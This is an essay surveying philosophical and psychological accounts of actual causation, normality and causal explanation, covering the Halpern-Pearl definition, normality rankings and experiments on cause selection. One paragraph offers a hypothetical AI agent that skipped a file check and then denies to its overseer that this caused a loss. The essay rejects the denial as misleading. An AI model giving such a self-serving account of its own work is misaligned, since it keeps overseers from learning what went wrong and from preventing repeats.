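Voting is a good test of the measure because the measure makes exact predictions about it. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios* (2015), Tobias Gerstenberg, Halpern and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people how responsible particular committee members were for the result in 170 situations. Ratings rose the closer a voter was to being decisive, as the measure predicts. But they also rose when the vote was unexpected, such as when members voted against their own party. Chockler and Halpern's formula doesn't distinguish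 loyal voters from rebels, so it captures only part of what people judge. Normality is another part.

The formula also does not account for what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what the agent believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

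### When a person and a machine act together

An AI system makes it harder to say where the causal chain should stop, because people may regard it as an agent, a tool or something in between. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about a pedestrian killed by a car under the shared control of two drivers, each either a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

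The degree of responsibility can't explain that difference, because both drivers score 1 if each could have prevented the death by acting correctly. People seem more willing to end an explanation at the human driver, as Hart and Honoré would have expected. But Awad and colleagues measured blame, which may not match judgments about causes.

However, people treat AI differently from other equipment. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy compared car warning systems that used AI with ones that did not. Participants described both kinds as tools, but they divided responsibility between the driver and the warning system only when the system used AI. They also credited the AI more when the driver avoided an accident than they blamed it when the driver did not.

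## Definitions of causation that include normality

Chockler and Halpern's formula gives a score of 0 to anyone who isn't a cause, so it needs a definition of an actual cause. The but-for test isn't adequate, because it fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed an influential definition in 2001, based on structural causal models, and revised it in 2005 to deal with a counterexample. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made it simpler and stricter. None of the three versions includes normality, but Halpern and others have argued for adding it, because a definition based on equations alone gives odd answers in some simple cases.

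### The Halpern-Pearl definition

In the 2015 version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the event would have prevented the outcome, provided that some set of other variables (possibly none) stayed at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

Let X = x be the event, and let W be the variables that stay at their actual values, w. The second condition requires some alternative value x′ such that the outcome does not occur when X = x′ and W = w. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so any single event that passes the but-for test is an actual cause. The third condition removes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" would also count as a cause.

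Holding variables fixed is what solves the problem of backup causes. Take Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, with Suzy's rock arriving first. Let ST and BT equal 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH equal 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS equal 1 if the bottle shatters:

SH = ST

BH = BT × (1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

Here "max" means the larger of the two values, so the bottle shatters if either rock hits it. Both children threw, so SH was 1, BH was 0 and BS was 1. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle instead, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. But the definition allows us to hold BH at its actual value of 0. With BH fixed, setting ST to 0 makes BS 0 as well, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if BT is set to 0, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whichever other variables are held at their actual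 values.

The result depends on including the variables for the hits. In a model with the single equation BS = max(ST, BT), the two children's throws have the same role, so no definition could distinguish between them. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

### An antidote without a poison

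Suppose that lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and that either would have burned it down. Holding one fixed doesn't make the fire depend on the other, because the one held fixed would have burned the forest anyway. According to the 2015 definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. The 2005 definition also allows variables, within limits, to take values they didn't have. It counts each event as a cause by itself, because the fire would have depended on the lightning if the arsonist had not dropped the match, and likewise for the match if the lightning had not struck.

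The trouble comes from a story that Hitchcock adapted from the philosopher Eric Hiddleston. An assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last moment not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote, which would have neutralised the poison had there been any. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, yet the equations match those of the fire:

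| | Forest fire | Antidote |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient factor | L = 1: lightning strikes | N = 1: the assassin adds no poison |
| The other sufficient factor | M = 1: the arsonist drops a match | A = 1: the bodyguard adds antidote |
| Outcome | F = 1: the forest burns | V = 1: the victim survives |
| Equation | F = max(L, M) | V = max(N, A) |
| What happened | L = 1, M = 1, F = 1 | N = 1, A = 1, V = 1 |

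Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat the antidote and the match the same way. The 2005 version calls each a cause, and the 2015 version calls each part of a cause. Halpern doesn't find the 2015 answer so unreasonable, since the victim would have died if the assassin had added the poison and the bodyguard had not added the antidote. But he also suggests that an event people expected, such as someone surviving a cup of coffee, may not need a cause.

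### Ranking possible worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, add a ranking of possible worlds by normality. A world is a complete list of values for the variables in the model, such as "no lightning, no match, no fire". One world is more normal than another if it has a more typical value for at least one variable and a less typical value for none. If each world has a more typical value for some variable, the two are usually incomparable, meaning neither is at least as normal as the other. "Typical" covers statistical, prescriptive and functional norms.

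They then tighten the definition. To show that an event is a cause, one has to describe an altered world in which the event and the outcome are both absent. Halpern and Hitchcock call this world a witness, and they accept it only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. If several causes pass, the one with the most normal witness is the best cause, and people should be most willing to cite it. Halpern and Hitchcock apply this rule to the 2005 definition, and Halpern says it works for the 2015 one without change. The results for the main examples are:

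| Candidate cause | Actual world | Witness | Is the witness at least as normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, or the match | Lightning, match, fire | No lightning, no match, no fire | Yes |
| Antidote | No poison, antidote, survival | Poison, no antidote, death | No, they are incomparable |
| Professor taking a pen | Both take pens, none left | Only the assistant takes one | Yes |
| Assistant taking a pen | Both take pens, none left | Only the professor takes one | At best equally normal |

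Halpern and Hitchcock assume that people typically put neither poison nor antidote in coffee. The witness for the antidote, a world with poison and no antidote, is therefore more typical than the actual world in one respect and less typical in another, so the antidote is not a cause. Some readers objected that poisoning drinks is quite typical of assassins. Halpern and Hitchcock replied that it is still wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. An earlier version of the theory, in Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), ranked every pair of worlds. It could exclude the antidote as a cause only by treating the world with the needless antidote as more normal than the world with the unopposed poison, which Halpern and Hitchcock found less natural.

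The professor and the assistant play the same role in the equation, since the shortage occurs only if both take a pen. They differ only in how normal their witnesses are. The professor's witness ranks as more normal because everyone in it follows the rules, while the professor still breaks one in the assistant's witness. If taking a pen is as normal for an assistant as leaving it, the assistant is a weaker cause than the professor, and if taking it is more normal, the assistant is not a cause at all.

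This comparison also explains why people's ratings of the assistant depend on the professor. When Sytsma and colleagues repeated the pen experiment, the assistant's average rating rose from 2.51 to 3.53 on a seven-point scale if the professor had permission too. However, the method works only if people can tell whether someone broke the rule without first deciding what caused the problem. A rule such as "don't cause problems" would make the reasoning circular.

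Grading also gives a reason why responsibility would weaken along a causal chain. Suppose a match ignites some rum on a ship, the ship burns, its insurer takes a huge loss, and an unstable executive at the insurer commits suicide. The loss led to the death only because the executive was unstable. For the match to lead to it, there also had to be rum near the match, more flammable material near the rum, and a policy with that insurer. A world that shows the death depending on the match has to keep all these unusual conditions, so the match is a weaker cause of the death than the loss is.

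The theory fits Hart and Honoré's principle about deliberate acts less well. Suppose Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Halpern and Hitchcock rank malice as less typical than negligence, and negligence as less typical than carelessness. Anne's negligence is therefore a better cause than Bob's act if he was careless, but a worse one if he was malicious. However, the theory still counts her negligence as a cause when Bob is malicious, whereas the law would not.

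### Cases the ranking gets wrong

Abnormal deflation is a more serious problem. Diane's coffee had its usual sugar and, unusually, cream. Either was enough for her to enjoy it, but adults credit the sugar. The only witness for either ingredient as a cause is the world with neither, which lacks the usual sugar but also lacks the unusual cream. That world is therefore incomparable with the actual one, and the theory implies that neither the sugar nor the cream caused Diane's enjoyment. If the world with neither counted as normal enough, both would be causes of equal grade, so no ranking puts the sugar first. Halpern and Hitchcock were writing before anyone had reported deflation, but it limits how well their theory describes people's judgments.

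The theory also has trouble with Suzy and Billy if Suzy throws rocks every day and Billy hardly ever does. In any witness for Suzy's throw, Suzy doesn't throw, which is unusual for her. Even if Billy doesn't throw either, the witness is at best incomparable in normality with what happened. The theory would then not count Suzy's throw as a cause, although her rock broke the bottle. In the simulated collisions, how often each object moved didn't affect people's ratings, and Woodward concludes from such cases that some correct judgments about actual causes involve no selection by normality.

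Halpern and Hitchcock could reply that throwing a rock is abnormal in another sense, because it disturbs things that would otherwise stay at rest. Their framework allows this reply, since they designed it to represent whatever kind of normality matters in a given context. But if the modeler can switch to whichever kind gives the right result, the ranking doesn't explain that result.

A referee raised a similar worry about normal events. A dam holds after abnormally heavy rain, and a town escapes a flood. Dams typically hold, so a world in which this one breaks seems less normal than the actual one, and the dam's holding would not be a cause of the town's escape. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that what is typical of a dam can depend on the weather, and that it would not be atypical for the dam to break under such rain.

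Halpern and Hitchcock need a more elaborate adjustment for a story in which two bodyguards fake a rescue. One adds antidote to the victim's drink, and the other then adds poison. Many people deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive, since without it there would have been no poison. But if we hold the poison fixed, the victim dies without the antidote, so the Halpern-Pearl definition counts the antidote as a cause. Calling both substances atypical doesn't help, because the witness, the scenario with poison but no antidote, is then more normal than the actual world, which contains both. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank the second bodyguard's possible intentions from most to least typical as harmless, deceitful and murderous. Only a murderer would add poison without the antidote, so the witness is no longer normal enough to make the antidote a cause.

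That is a sensible description of the plot, but it is hard to see how anyone would have arrived at this ranking without knowing which answer it had to produce. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, objects that normality rankings introduce unclarity and predict conflicting intuitions where people's judgments are firm.

### Blaming the model instead

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, reject the ranking and argue that the antidote model is a bad one. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, explains their solution. They require a model to include "enough events to capture the essential structure" of the situation, and the model of the antidote leaves out whether the antidote neutralised any poison. Let R equal 1 if it did:

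R = (1 − N) × A

V = max(N, R)

In the actual world, N and A were 1, R was 0 and V was 1. If the bodyguard had not added the antidote, the victim would still have survived, and holding other variables fixed makes no difference. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote isn't even part of a cause, because if we hold R at 0, the victim's survival depends on the assassin's restraint alone, and adding the antidote to the cause would break the third condition. The same reasoning ruled out Billy as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock mention this solution in a footnote and call it "arguably preferable", although it makes their own treatment of the case unnecessary.

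But the same technique can also clear the arsonist. Let K equal 1 if the match starts the fire without any lightning:

K = (1 − L) × M

F = max(L, K)

These equations again match those of the antidote example, but now the lightning is a cause and the match isn't even part of one. Halpern discusses this model and thinks the result is reasonable, because someone who includes K evidently cares only about whether the lightning was responsible. Anyone who wants facts about causation to be independent of what people care about can't give that reply, and needs a principled reason to include R and leave out K.

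McDonald tries to provide one by distinguishing two kinds of intermediate event. Suzy's rock hitting a window comes between her throw and the glass breaking, and once we know whether the rock hit, the throw makes no further difference. A model can omit such an event. Neutralisation is different because the victim's survival depends both on whether it happened and, separately, on whether there was poison. McDonald requires a model to include every event of this second kind. Under this rule, a neighbourhood patrol also causes a family to sleep undisturbed if it stops a burglary, but not if it walks the streets on a night when nobody attempts one.

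K occupies the same position in its equations as R does, so the rule might seem to require K as well. But McDonald also accepts the usual requirement that different variables represent distinct events. A defender could say that "the match starts the fire without lightning" isn't distinct from the absence of lightning, whereas a chemical reaction is a separate event from adding the poison. The solution then depends on an account of when events are distinct, which may be easier to give than an account of normality and doesn't rely on norms such as the office rules about pens.

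However, richer models don't help with the professor and the assistant. A model in which the shortage depended on both of them is already complete, and it counts both as causes. If people name only the professor, the explanation must lie in how they choose or judge causes.

### Defaults without rules

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow takes a middle position. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow 2018) presents an early version of a theory he published in 2021. In this theory, a causal model specifies variables, their values and equations, and also which values are default and which are "deviant", meaning departures from the default. His main examples are networks of simplified neurons, where dormancy is the default and firing is deviant because a neuron stays dormant unless something stimulates it.

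Gallow thinks that equations alone can't determine what causes what. Suppose a boulder comes loose above a hiker, who sees it and jumps aside. The boulder's coming loose does not cause the hiker to survive, yet the equations match those of a case in which one cause pre-empts another. Gallow starts from the idea that one event produces another if an unbroken chain of deviant states, or departures from a default, connects them. The hiker's survival is not a departure from the default, so no such chain leads from the boulder to it.

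Production is too narrow to be all of causation, and whether a chain looks unbroken can also depend on how many intermediate steps the model includes. Gallow therefore requires that removing an inessential variable never changes the verdict, and he weakens production just enough to meet that requirement. The requirement is useful because two people who describe the same events in different detail shouldn't reach different conclusions about what caused what.

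McDonald counts Gallow's defaults as a normative addition to causal models, but they need not involve rules, since whether a neuron fires by itself is a fact about neurons. Outside such simple systems, the distinction between defaults and other states is less clear. Gallow suggests that what counts as a default may depend on other circumstances, so that death might be the default for someone whose food is poisoned. He also admits that no theory of this kind is complete without an independent account of which states are defaults. In *How to trace a causal process* (Gallow 2023), he still takes the distinction for granted. If defaults are only the states things stay in when nothing disturbs them, they don't distinguish the professor from the assistant either, because both disturbed the pens.

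### Can two observers both be right?

Everyone in this debate can agree that the equations describe something objective, as Halpern and Hitchcock say explicitly. In their theory, the equations determine what would have happened under each change, and the normality ranking does not affect this. Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, argues that one kind of model can represent both the equations and the ranking. The dispute is about actual causation, which philosophers such as Lewis also treat as objective. On their view, norms influence only which causes people mention. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that "actual causation is the wrong place to look for objectivity", because its purpose is to assign responsibility for an outcome after the event.

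Their example is a neighbour who doesn't water a homeowner's flowers during hot weather. Philosophers agree that the flowers would have lived if the weather had been cool or the neighbour had watered them, but they disagree about whether the neighbour's omission was a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent each view as a different ranking:

| View | How normal is the world in which the neighbour waters the flowers? |
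|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Less normal than what happened |
| Omissions are secondary causes | At least as normal as what happened, but less so than cool weather |
| Omissions are full causes | About as normal as cool weather |
| Only omissions that violate an expectation or duty are causes | Normal enough only if the neighbour was supposed to water them |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a view that makes normality part of causation itself. On this view, one event causes another only relative to a choice of normal states. People who seem to disagree about a cause may therefore not be contradicting each other. If they use different normal states, they are making different claims, and both can be true.

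Suppose the agent that skipped the file check tells its overseer, "Skipping the check did not cause the loss." The agent regards a night when the check runs as less normal than one when it doesn't, so on Halpern and Hitchcock's definition the statement is true by the agent's standard, though false by the overseer's. If normality affects only what people say about causes, the agent is wrong, because the records would have survived if the check had run. The agent and the overseer could still choose different causes to mention without either making a mistake. This second account seems to describe the case better, because the denial misleads the overseer about how to prevent the next loss, whatever the agent regards as normal.

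Halpern and Hitchcock think some rankings are better than others. A lawyer who denies that a client caused some harm has to defend the assumptions about what was normal, and others can criticise them. The overseer could likewise argue that a month of skipped checks doesn't make skipping them acceptable. But on Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, that argument is about norms, and it has to be settled before anyone can say whether the skipped check was a cause.

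Nappo describes another source of disagreement, using an example from the philosopher R. G. Collingwood. After a car accident, an engineer blames the bad road and a police officer blames the car's speed. They may have different variables in mind. Defenders of causal models often see it as an advantage that causal claims are relative to the choice of model, but Nappo thinks people agree and disagree about causes in a deeper way than this allows. Such relativity seems unnecessary in this case, since the engineer and the officer could each add the other's variable and agree that both factors contributed.

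Woodward's view that people ask different causal questions explains this most easily. Their interests determine which question they ask, but a clear question can have an objective answer. For instance, whether a poison killed a particular person doesn't depend on how often people swallow it, although its rarity may affect whether anyone cites it as the cause.

This favours leaving normality out of the definition of an actual cause and using it to explain selection. Omissions are the difficult cases for that choice. Without a further restriction, the Queen's failure to water Jack's plants is as much a cause of their death as Jack's own failure, and people who deny it are mistaken. Blanchard and Schaffer propose a separate restriction on models for omissions. If no such restriction works without appealing to what people are supposed to do, then norms belong in the definition, at least when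 the candidate cause is an omission.

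## What listeners infer from the cause they are given

If normality affects which cause people cite rather than what counts as a cause, choosing causes this way may help listeners. A listener who knows how speakers choose can learn more from an explanation than its literal meaning, even when it leaves out a cause, as when someone says that the forest burned because of the lightning and doesn't mention the dry wood.

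### What selection might be for

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe observe that people don't need the concept of an actual cause to predict events or make rational decisions. They propose that it helps people find good places to intervene. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference From Explanation*, show how this could work with two billiard balls, which have to get past blockers before they can knock a third ball through a gate. Ball A gets past its blocker 20% of the time and ball B 80%. The table compares making sure that a ball gets through with making sure that it doesn't, and gives the difference in the probability that the third ball goes through the gate:

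| | Acting on ball A (20%) | Acting on ball B (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome needs both balls | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| Either ball is enough | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

The unusual event is the better place to intervene when the outcome needs both events, and the usual event is better when either one is enough. This matches abnormal inflation and deflation, respectively.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo and others propose instead that people favour causes that would still produce the outcome in other circumstances. Lightning would start a fire in most dry forests, but most dry forests don't burn, because nothing ignites them. *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) connects the two ideas by arguing that a cause that keeps working when circumstances change is also useful to act on. The proposals differ when either cause alone is enough. Each ball would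 then send the third through the gate whatever the other did, so reliability doesn't explain why people prefer the usual one. An explanation also has to consider what happens when the cause is absent.

Explanations have to select from the factors that actually contributed to the outcome, so usefulness for the future can't be the only criterion. If a patient takes an effective drug but recovers for some other reason, the drug doesn't explain the recovery, even if it would be a good choice next time.

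Kirfel and colleagues argue that explanations can help listeners choose the best action, because they often know neither the probabilities nor the causal structure and may not be able to work it out themselves. If such a listener hears that the third ball went through because ball A did, they can conclude only that either A was unlikely and the outcome needed both balls, or A was likely and either ball was enough. In both cases, A was the better ball to act on.

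### Working out what the speaker left unsaid

Suppose your flatmate Suzy must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You remember that she is good at one and bad at the other, but not which. She tells you, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" You would probably guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

Kirfel and colleagues tested this kind of inference with 154 participants, after exclusions. Some watched clips of the billiard balls, and others watched an animated version of the motion-detector story, in which the boss has told either Billy or Suzy to stay away. Each participant learned one causal structure and chose which of two causes better explained the outcome. They then saw another case without learning which cause was abnormal. An observer named Ben, who had seen everything, explained the outcome by citing one of the two causes. Participants used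 a slider to show whether they thought the cause Ben cited was normal (0) or abnormal (100).

The average answer was 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when either was enough. Since 50 meant "unsure", the second inference was weak, and about four in ten participants leaned the other way. Participants' own choices of which cause to cite were also lopsided, with 89% citing the abnormal cause when the outcome needed both and 32% still citing it when either was enough. Kirfel and colleagues suggest that speakers aim both to point out a good place to intervene and to mention something the listener wouldn't have assumed. Both aims favour the abnormal cause when the outcome needs both causes, but they conflict when either is enough. That conflict could also explain why deflation tends to be the smaller effect.

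A second experiment, with 143 participants, reversed the task. Participants knew which cause was abnormal but not whether the outcome needed both. On a scale from 0 (either was enough) to 100 (it needed both), their ratings averaged 74 when Ben cited the abnormal cause and 27 when he cited the normal one.

Bayes' rule gives a standard for these answers. In this experiment, 87% of participants themselves cited the abnormal cause when the outcome needed both, and 33% did when either was enough. If they expected Ben to choose as they did, and thought the two structures equally likely beforehand, then:

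P(needs both | Ben cites the abnormal cause) = (0.87 × 0.5) / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725

That is very close to the average of 74. If Ben cites the normal cause, the corresponding figures are 0.13 and 0.67, and the answer is about 0.16, so participants drew a weaker conclusion than the rule supports. Kirfel and colleagues report a close match, but they mistakenly give 0.275 for this case, which is the probability that either cause was enough if Ben cites the *abnormal* one.

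Listeners seem to interpret an explanation by asking what they would have said themselves. For the 80 participants whose own choices followed the usual pattern, the average answer differed by 59 points depending on which cause Ben cited. For the 44 who chose the abnormal cause under both structures, it differed by only 31. If those 44 had thought that Ben always cites the abnormal cause, they should have learned nothing about the structure from his choice. Perhaps they had a weaker form of the usual tendency, or realised that other people choose differently.

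Outside the laboratory, there are usually more than two possible structures. Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, asked 298 people to discover the hidden rule of a game with four urns, in which the chances of drawing a coloured ball were 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. A player won with a coloured ball from the 0.4 urn, or with coloured balls from both the 0.9 and 0.1 urns. Participants saw the results of ten rounds and then predicted the result for all 16 possible combinations of draws:

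| What participants learned about the ten rounds | Average correct out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Results, plus the causes people would be expected to cite | 12.76 |
| Results only | 11.93 |
| Results, plus other true causes | 11.01 |

Navarre and colleagues used the necessity-sufficiency and effect size models to predict which causes people would cite. The third group heard only true explanations, yet did worse than people who heard none. These explanations never named the top-ranked cause, which made them worse than explanations chosen at random from all the causes. Even the well-chosen explanations often didn't reveal the whole rule. Many participants in the first two groups settled on the simpler rule that only the 0.4 urn mattered, which gives 14 correct answers.

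A shared habit of selecting causes therefore helps people communicate, but this doesn't explain why people have this habit rather than another. As Kirfel and colleagues point out, listeners could draw all the same inferences if everyone's preferences were reversed. Something else must explain the direction of the preference, and one possibility is that people prefer to cite the cause that is the best place to intervene.

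### Explaining to someone who is about to act

*Do as I explain* tests that candidate by varying what the listener can do. Its 590 participants played a game in which a blue switch came on 80% of the time and an orange one 20%. Under one set of rules, a team scored a point only if both switches came on, and under another, one was enough. In other versions, the team lost a point instead. After a round in which both came on, a teammate who knew the rules but not the probabilities, and who was about to act on one switch, asked why they had scored (or lost) the point. Participants could cite either switch or answer that both explanations were equally good.

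Depending on the version, the teammate could set a switch directly, change its probability by 20 percentage points, or fix its probability at 90% (or at 10%, to avoid losing a point). The best switch to act on was:

| Rules and goal | Set the switch | Change by 20 points | Fix at 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both, win a point | Orange | Orange | Orange |
| Needs both, avoid a loss | Either | Orange | Blue |
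| One is enough, win a point | Either | Blue | Orange |
| One is enough, avoid a loss | Blue | Blue | Blue |

In eight of the twelve cases, this is also the switch people would usually cite. The other four distinguish the intervention proposal from a fixed preference for abnormal or normal causes. For example, suppose one switch is enough to win and the teammate can fix either switch's chance of coming on at 90%. Fixing the orange switch gives a 98% chance of a point, because the blue one will probably come on anyway. Fixing the blue switch gives a 92% chance.

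Across the twelve conditions, people tended to cite the switch that was best to act on. But they answered "equally good" more often when explaining than when choosing a switch to act on themselves, presumably because both switches had caused the result. The researchers therefore modelled explanation as a trade-off between relevance (how well the teammate would do) and accuracy. This model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the explanations people chose, compared with 0.61 for relevance alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone.

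The experiment is good evidence that people can fit an explanation to what the listener is about to do, but weaker evidence about why they select causes in general. Participants had just picked a switch to act on and knew that their teammate would do the same, whereas most experiments on causal selection don't mention a listener or any action to take.

### A model of the conversation

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, offer a general model in which the choice of which cause to cite comes from how speakers and listeners reason about each other. They take an egalitarian view of what "because" literally means, so "the house burned because of the roof" is true if the roof was an actual cause of the fire, however normal the roof was.

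The model starts with a literal listener, who assigns a prior probability to each possible world *w*. A world consists of a causal structure and what happened. When the listener hears a message *m*, they rule out the worlds in which *m* is false and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. They then choose an action *a* and receive a reward R(*a*, *w*), which depends on the action and the real world.

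The speaker knows which world is real and considers how well the literal listener would do after each possible message:

U(m, w) = Σₐ π₀(a | m) × R(a, w)

Here π₀(*a* | *m*) is the probability that the literal listener takes action *a* after hearing *m*. The speaker chooses a message with probability

P(m | w) ∝ exp(β × [U(m, w) − cost(m)])

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how reliably the speaker picks the best message. The cost is the effort of producing and understanding the message, which is one reason not to list every cause.

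Finally, a pragmatic listener considers why the speaker chose that message. This listener multiplies the prior probability of each world by the probability that the speaker would have chosen *m* in it:

P(w | m) ∝ prior(w) × P(m | w)

An explanation is good to the extent that it improves this listener's results:

Goodness(m, w) = Σₐ π(a | m) × R(a, w) − Σₐ π_prior(a) × R(a, w)

The first sum is the pragmatic listener's expected reward after hearing the explanation, and the second is their expected reward without it. If goodness is negative, the explanation lowers the listener's expected reward.

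Research on directions, a different kind of explanation, gives some support for judging explanations by what listeners do after hearing them. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 sets of directions to hidden treasure and scored them by how well a simulated navigator followed them. People rated the higher-scoring directions as more helpful and took shorter paths when following them.

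### The thatched-roof fire

Harding and colleagues apply their model to a thatched house that burns down during a drought. Bob asks Alice why it caught fire. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not how fires start. He thinks four causal structures are equally likely: only the roof matters, only the drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough.

Suppose Alice is explaining a fire to Bob, and she knows he is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof. If a fire needs both a thatched roof and a second factor, she could truthfully cite either one. Each answer would let Bob rule out one possible causal structure, so they are equally informative. But "because of the roof" is more useful to him, because only that answer rules out the structure in which he could safely keep his thatch.

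The same reasoning applies to an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, in which a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence and a carriage-builder to a faulty brake block. Harding and colleagues say that each addresses an audience with a different decision to make. If the physician had witnessed the crash and had to testify about whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's injuries would be unhelpful.

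Often Alice won't know what Bob plans to do. Harding and colleagues then assume that she prepares him for a "manipulation game". Bob picks one factor to change in a situation drawn at random, and he scores a point if changing it would change whether the house burns. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of houses have thatched roofs and that there is a drought 60% of the time. Bob's expected scores are:

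| Factor Bob changes | Only the roof matters | Only the drought matters | A fire needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Drought | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If a fire needs both, for instance, changing the roof makes a difference only during a drought, which is 60% of the time.

If Alice cites the roof, a literal Bob rules out the second structure. Averaging over the other three, he expects to score 0.67 by changing the roof and 0.33 by changing the drought, so he picks the roof. If she cites the drought, he picks the drought. Alice can therefore choose which cause to cite from the column for the real structure. If a fire needs both, she should cite the roof, the rarer factor, because Bob will score 0.6 instead of 0.1. If either is enough, she should cite the drought, the more common factor, because he will score 0.9 instead of 0.4.

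A pragmatic Bob learns more from Alice citing the roof. He reasons that she would have cited the drought if either cause alone had been enough, so he also rules out that structure. Participants drew this inference about Ben.

By these numbers, a true explanation can also do harm. Without an explanation, Bob expects 0.5 from either factor and has to guess. If a fire really needs both, guessing scores 0.35 on average. Citing the roof raises his score to 0.6, for a goodness of 0.25, but citing the drought lowers it to 0.1, for a goodness of −0.25. Navarre and colleagues' third group may have been in a similar position.

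As Harding and colleagues note, Bob's score equals ΔP, which ignores how rare the factor is. The game therefore explains why Alice would choose one cause over another, but it explains people's ratings of a single cause only if they compare that cause with the alternatives.

Listeners can learn something from being told a cause they already know about. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether Charlie also minds that he forgot Charlie's birthday. Alice, who has time for only a few words, tells him, "Because you were late." A literal listener would learn nothing from this, but a pragmatic one would conclude that the birthday didn't matter, since Alice would otherwise have mentioned it.

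### What the listener takes on trust

Bob's conclusion about the birthday is safe only if Alice knows how Charlie feels and wants to help. The model assumes that the speaker knows all the facts and is perfectly cooperative. Harding and colleagues say future work could drop either assumption. They also propose relaxing the assumption that the listener already has every relevant variable in mind, because explanations are often most useful when they mention something the listener hadn't considered.

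There is little direct evidence here about listeners who doubt the speaker. In the experiments of Kirfel and colleagues, Ben had seen everything and had no reason to mislead anyone. Kirfel and colleagues predict that if listeners knew a speaker always cites abnormal causes, they would stop drawing conclusions about the structure when that speaker cited one, but the experiments didn't test this. Navarre and colleagues gave one group explanations that broke the usual pattern but didn't warn them, so the group's low scores don't show whether a warning would have helped.

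Speakers who don't know all the facts may also select causes in ways that listeners don't expect. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 participants explained events without seeing the state of every variable. They inferred the hidden states from the evidence and showed familiar patterns of selection, but their preferences departed from the predictions in important ways.

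The thatched-roof example also relies on the assumption that Alice and Bob agree about how common droughts and thatched roofs are. Harding and colleagues consider a Bob who is unsure which is rarer, but who can work it out from the cause Alice cites if he knows enough about the structure. They don't consider a Bob who is confident and wrong, and they don't include such disagreements among the extensions they propose.

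Suppose a fire needs both a thatched roof and a drought. Alice knows that thatch is rare, so she cites the roof. Bob, however, believes that 60% of houses have thatched roofs and that there is a drought only 10% of the time. If a fire needed both, he would expect a helpful speaker to cite the drought, which he thinks is rarer, so he wrongly concludes that a fire doesn't need both. He still picks the roof as the factor to change, so his mistake about what a fire needs may go unnoticed.

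## Whether language models judge normality and causes as people do

Alice's explanation misled Bob because they had different ideas of how common thatched roofs and droughts are. An AI agent that reports to an overseer is in Alice's position. To choose a helpful cause, it has to account for what the overseer considers normal. Most AI agents run on large language models, which learn to predict text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Much of that writing concerns what people find odd, rude or expected, so a model could plausibly learn what people ordinarily consider normal. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving models questions that people had already answered and comparing the answers.

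### What most people find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could predict people's ratings of how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview or cry on a bus. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios. 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for every scenario. Its estimates differed from the actual averages by 0.68 points on average, less than any participant's ratings did.

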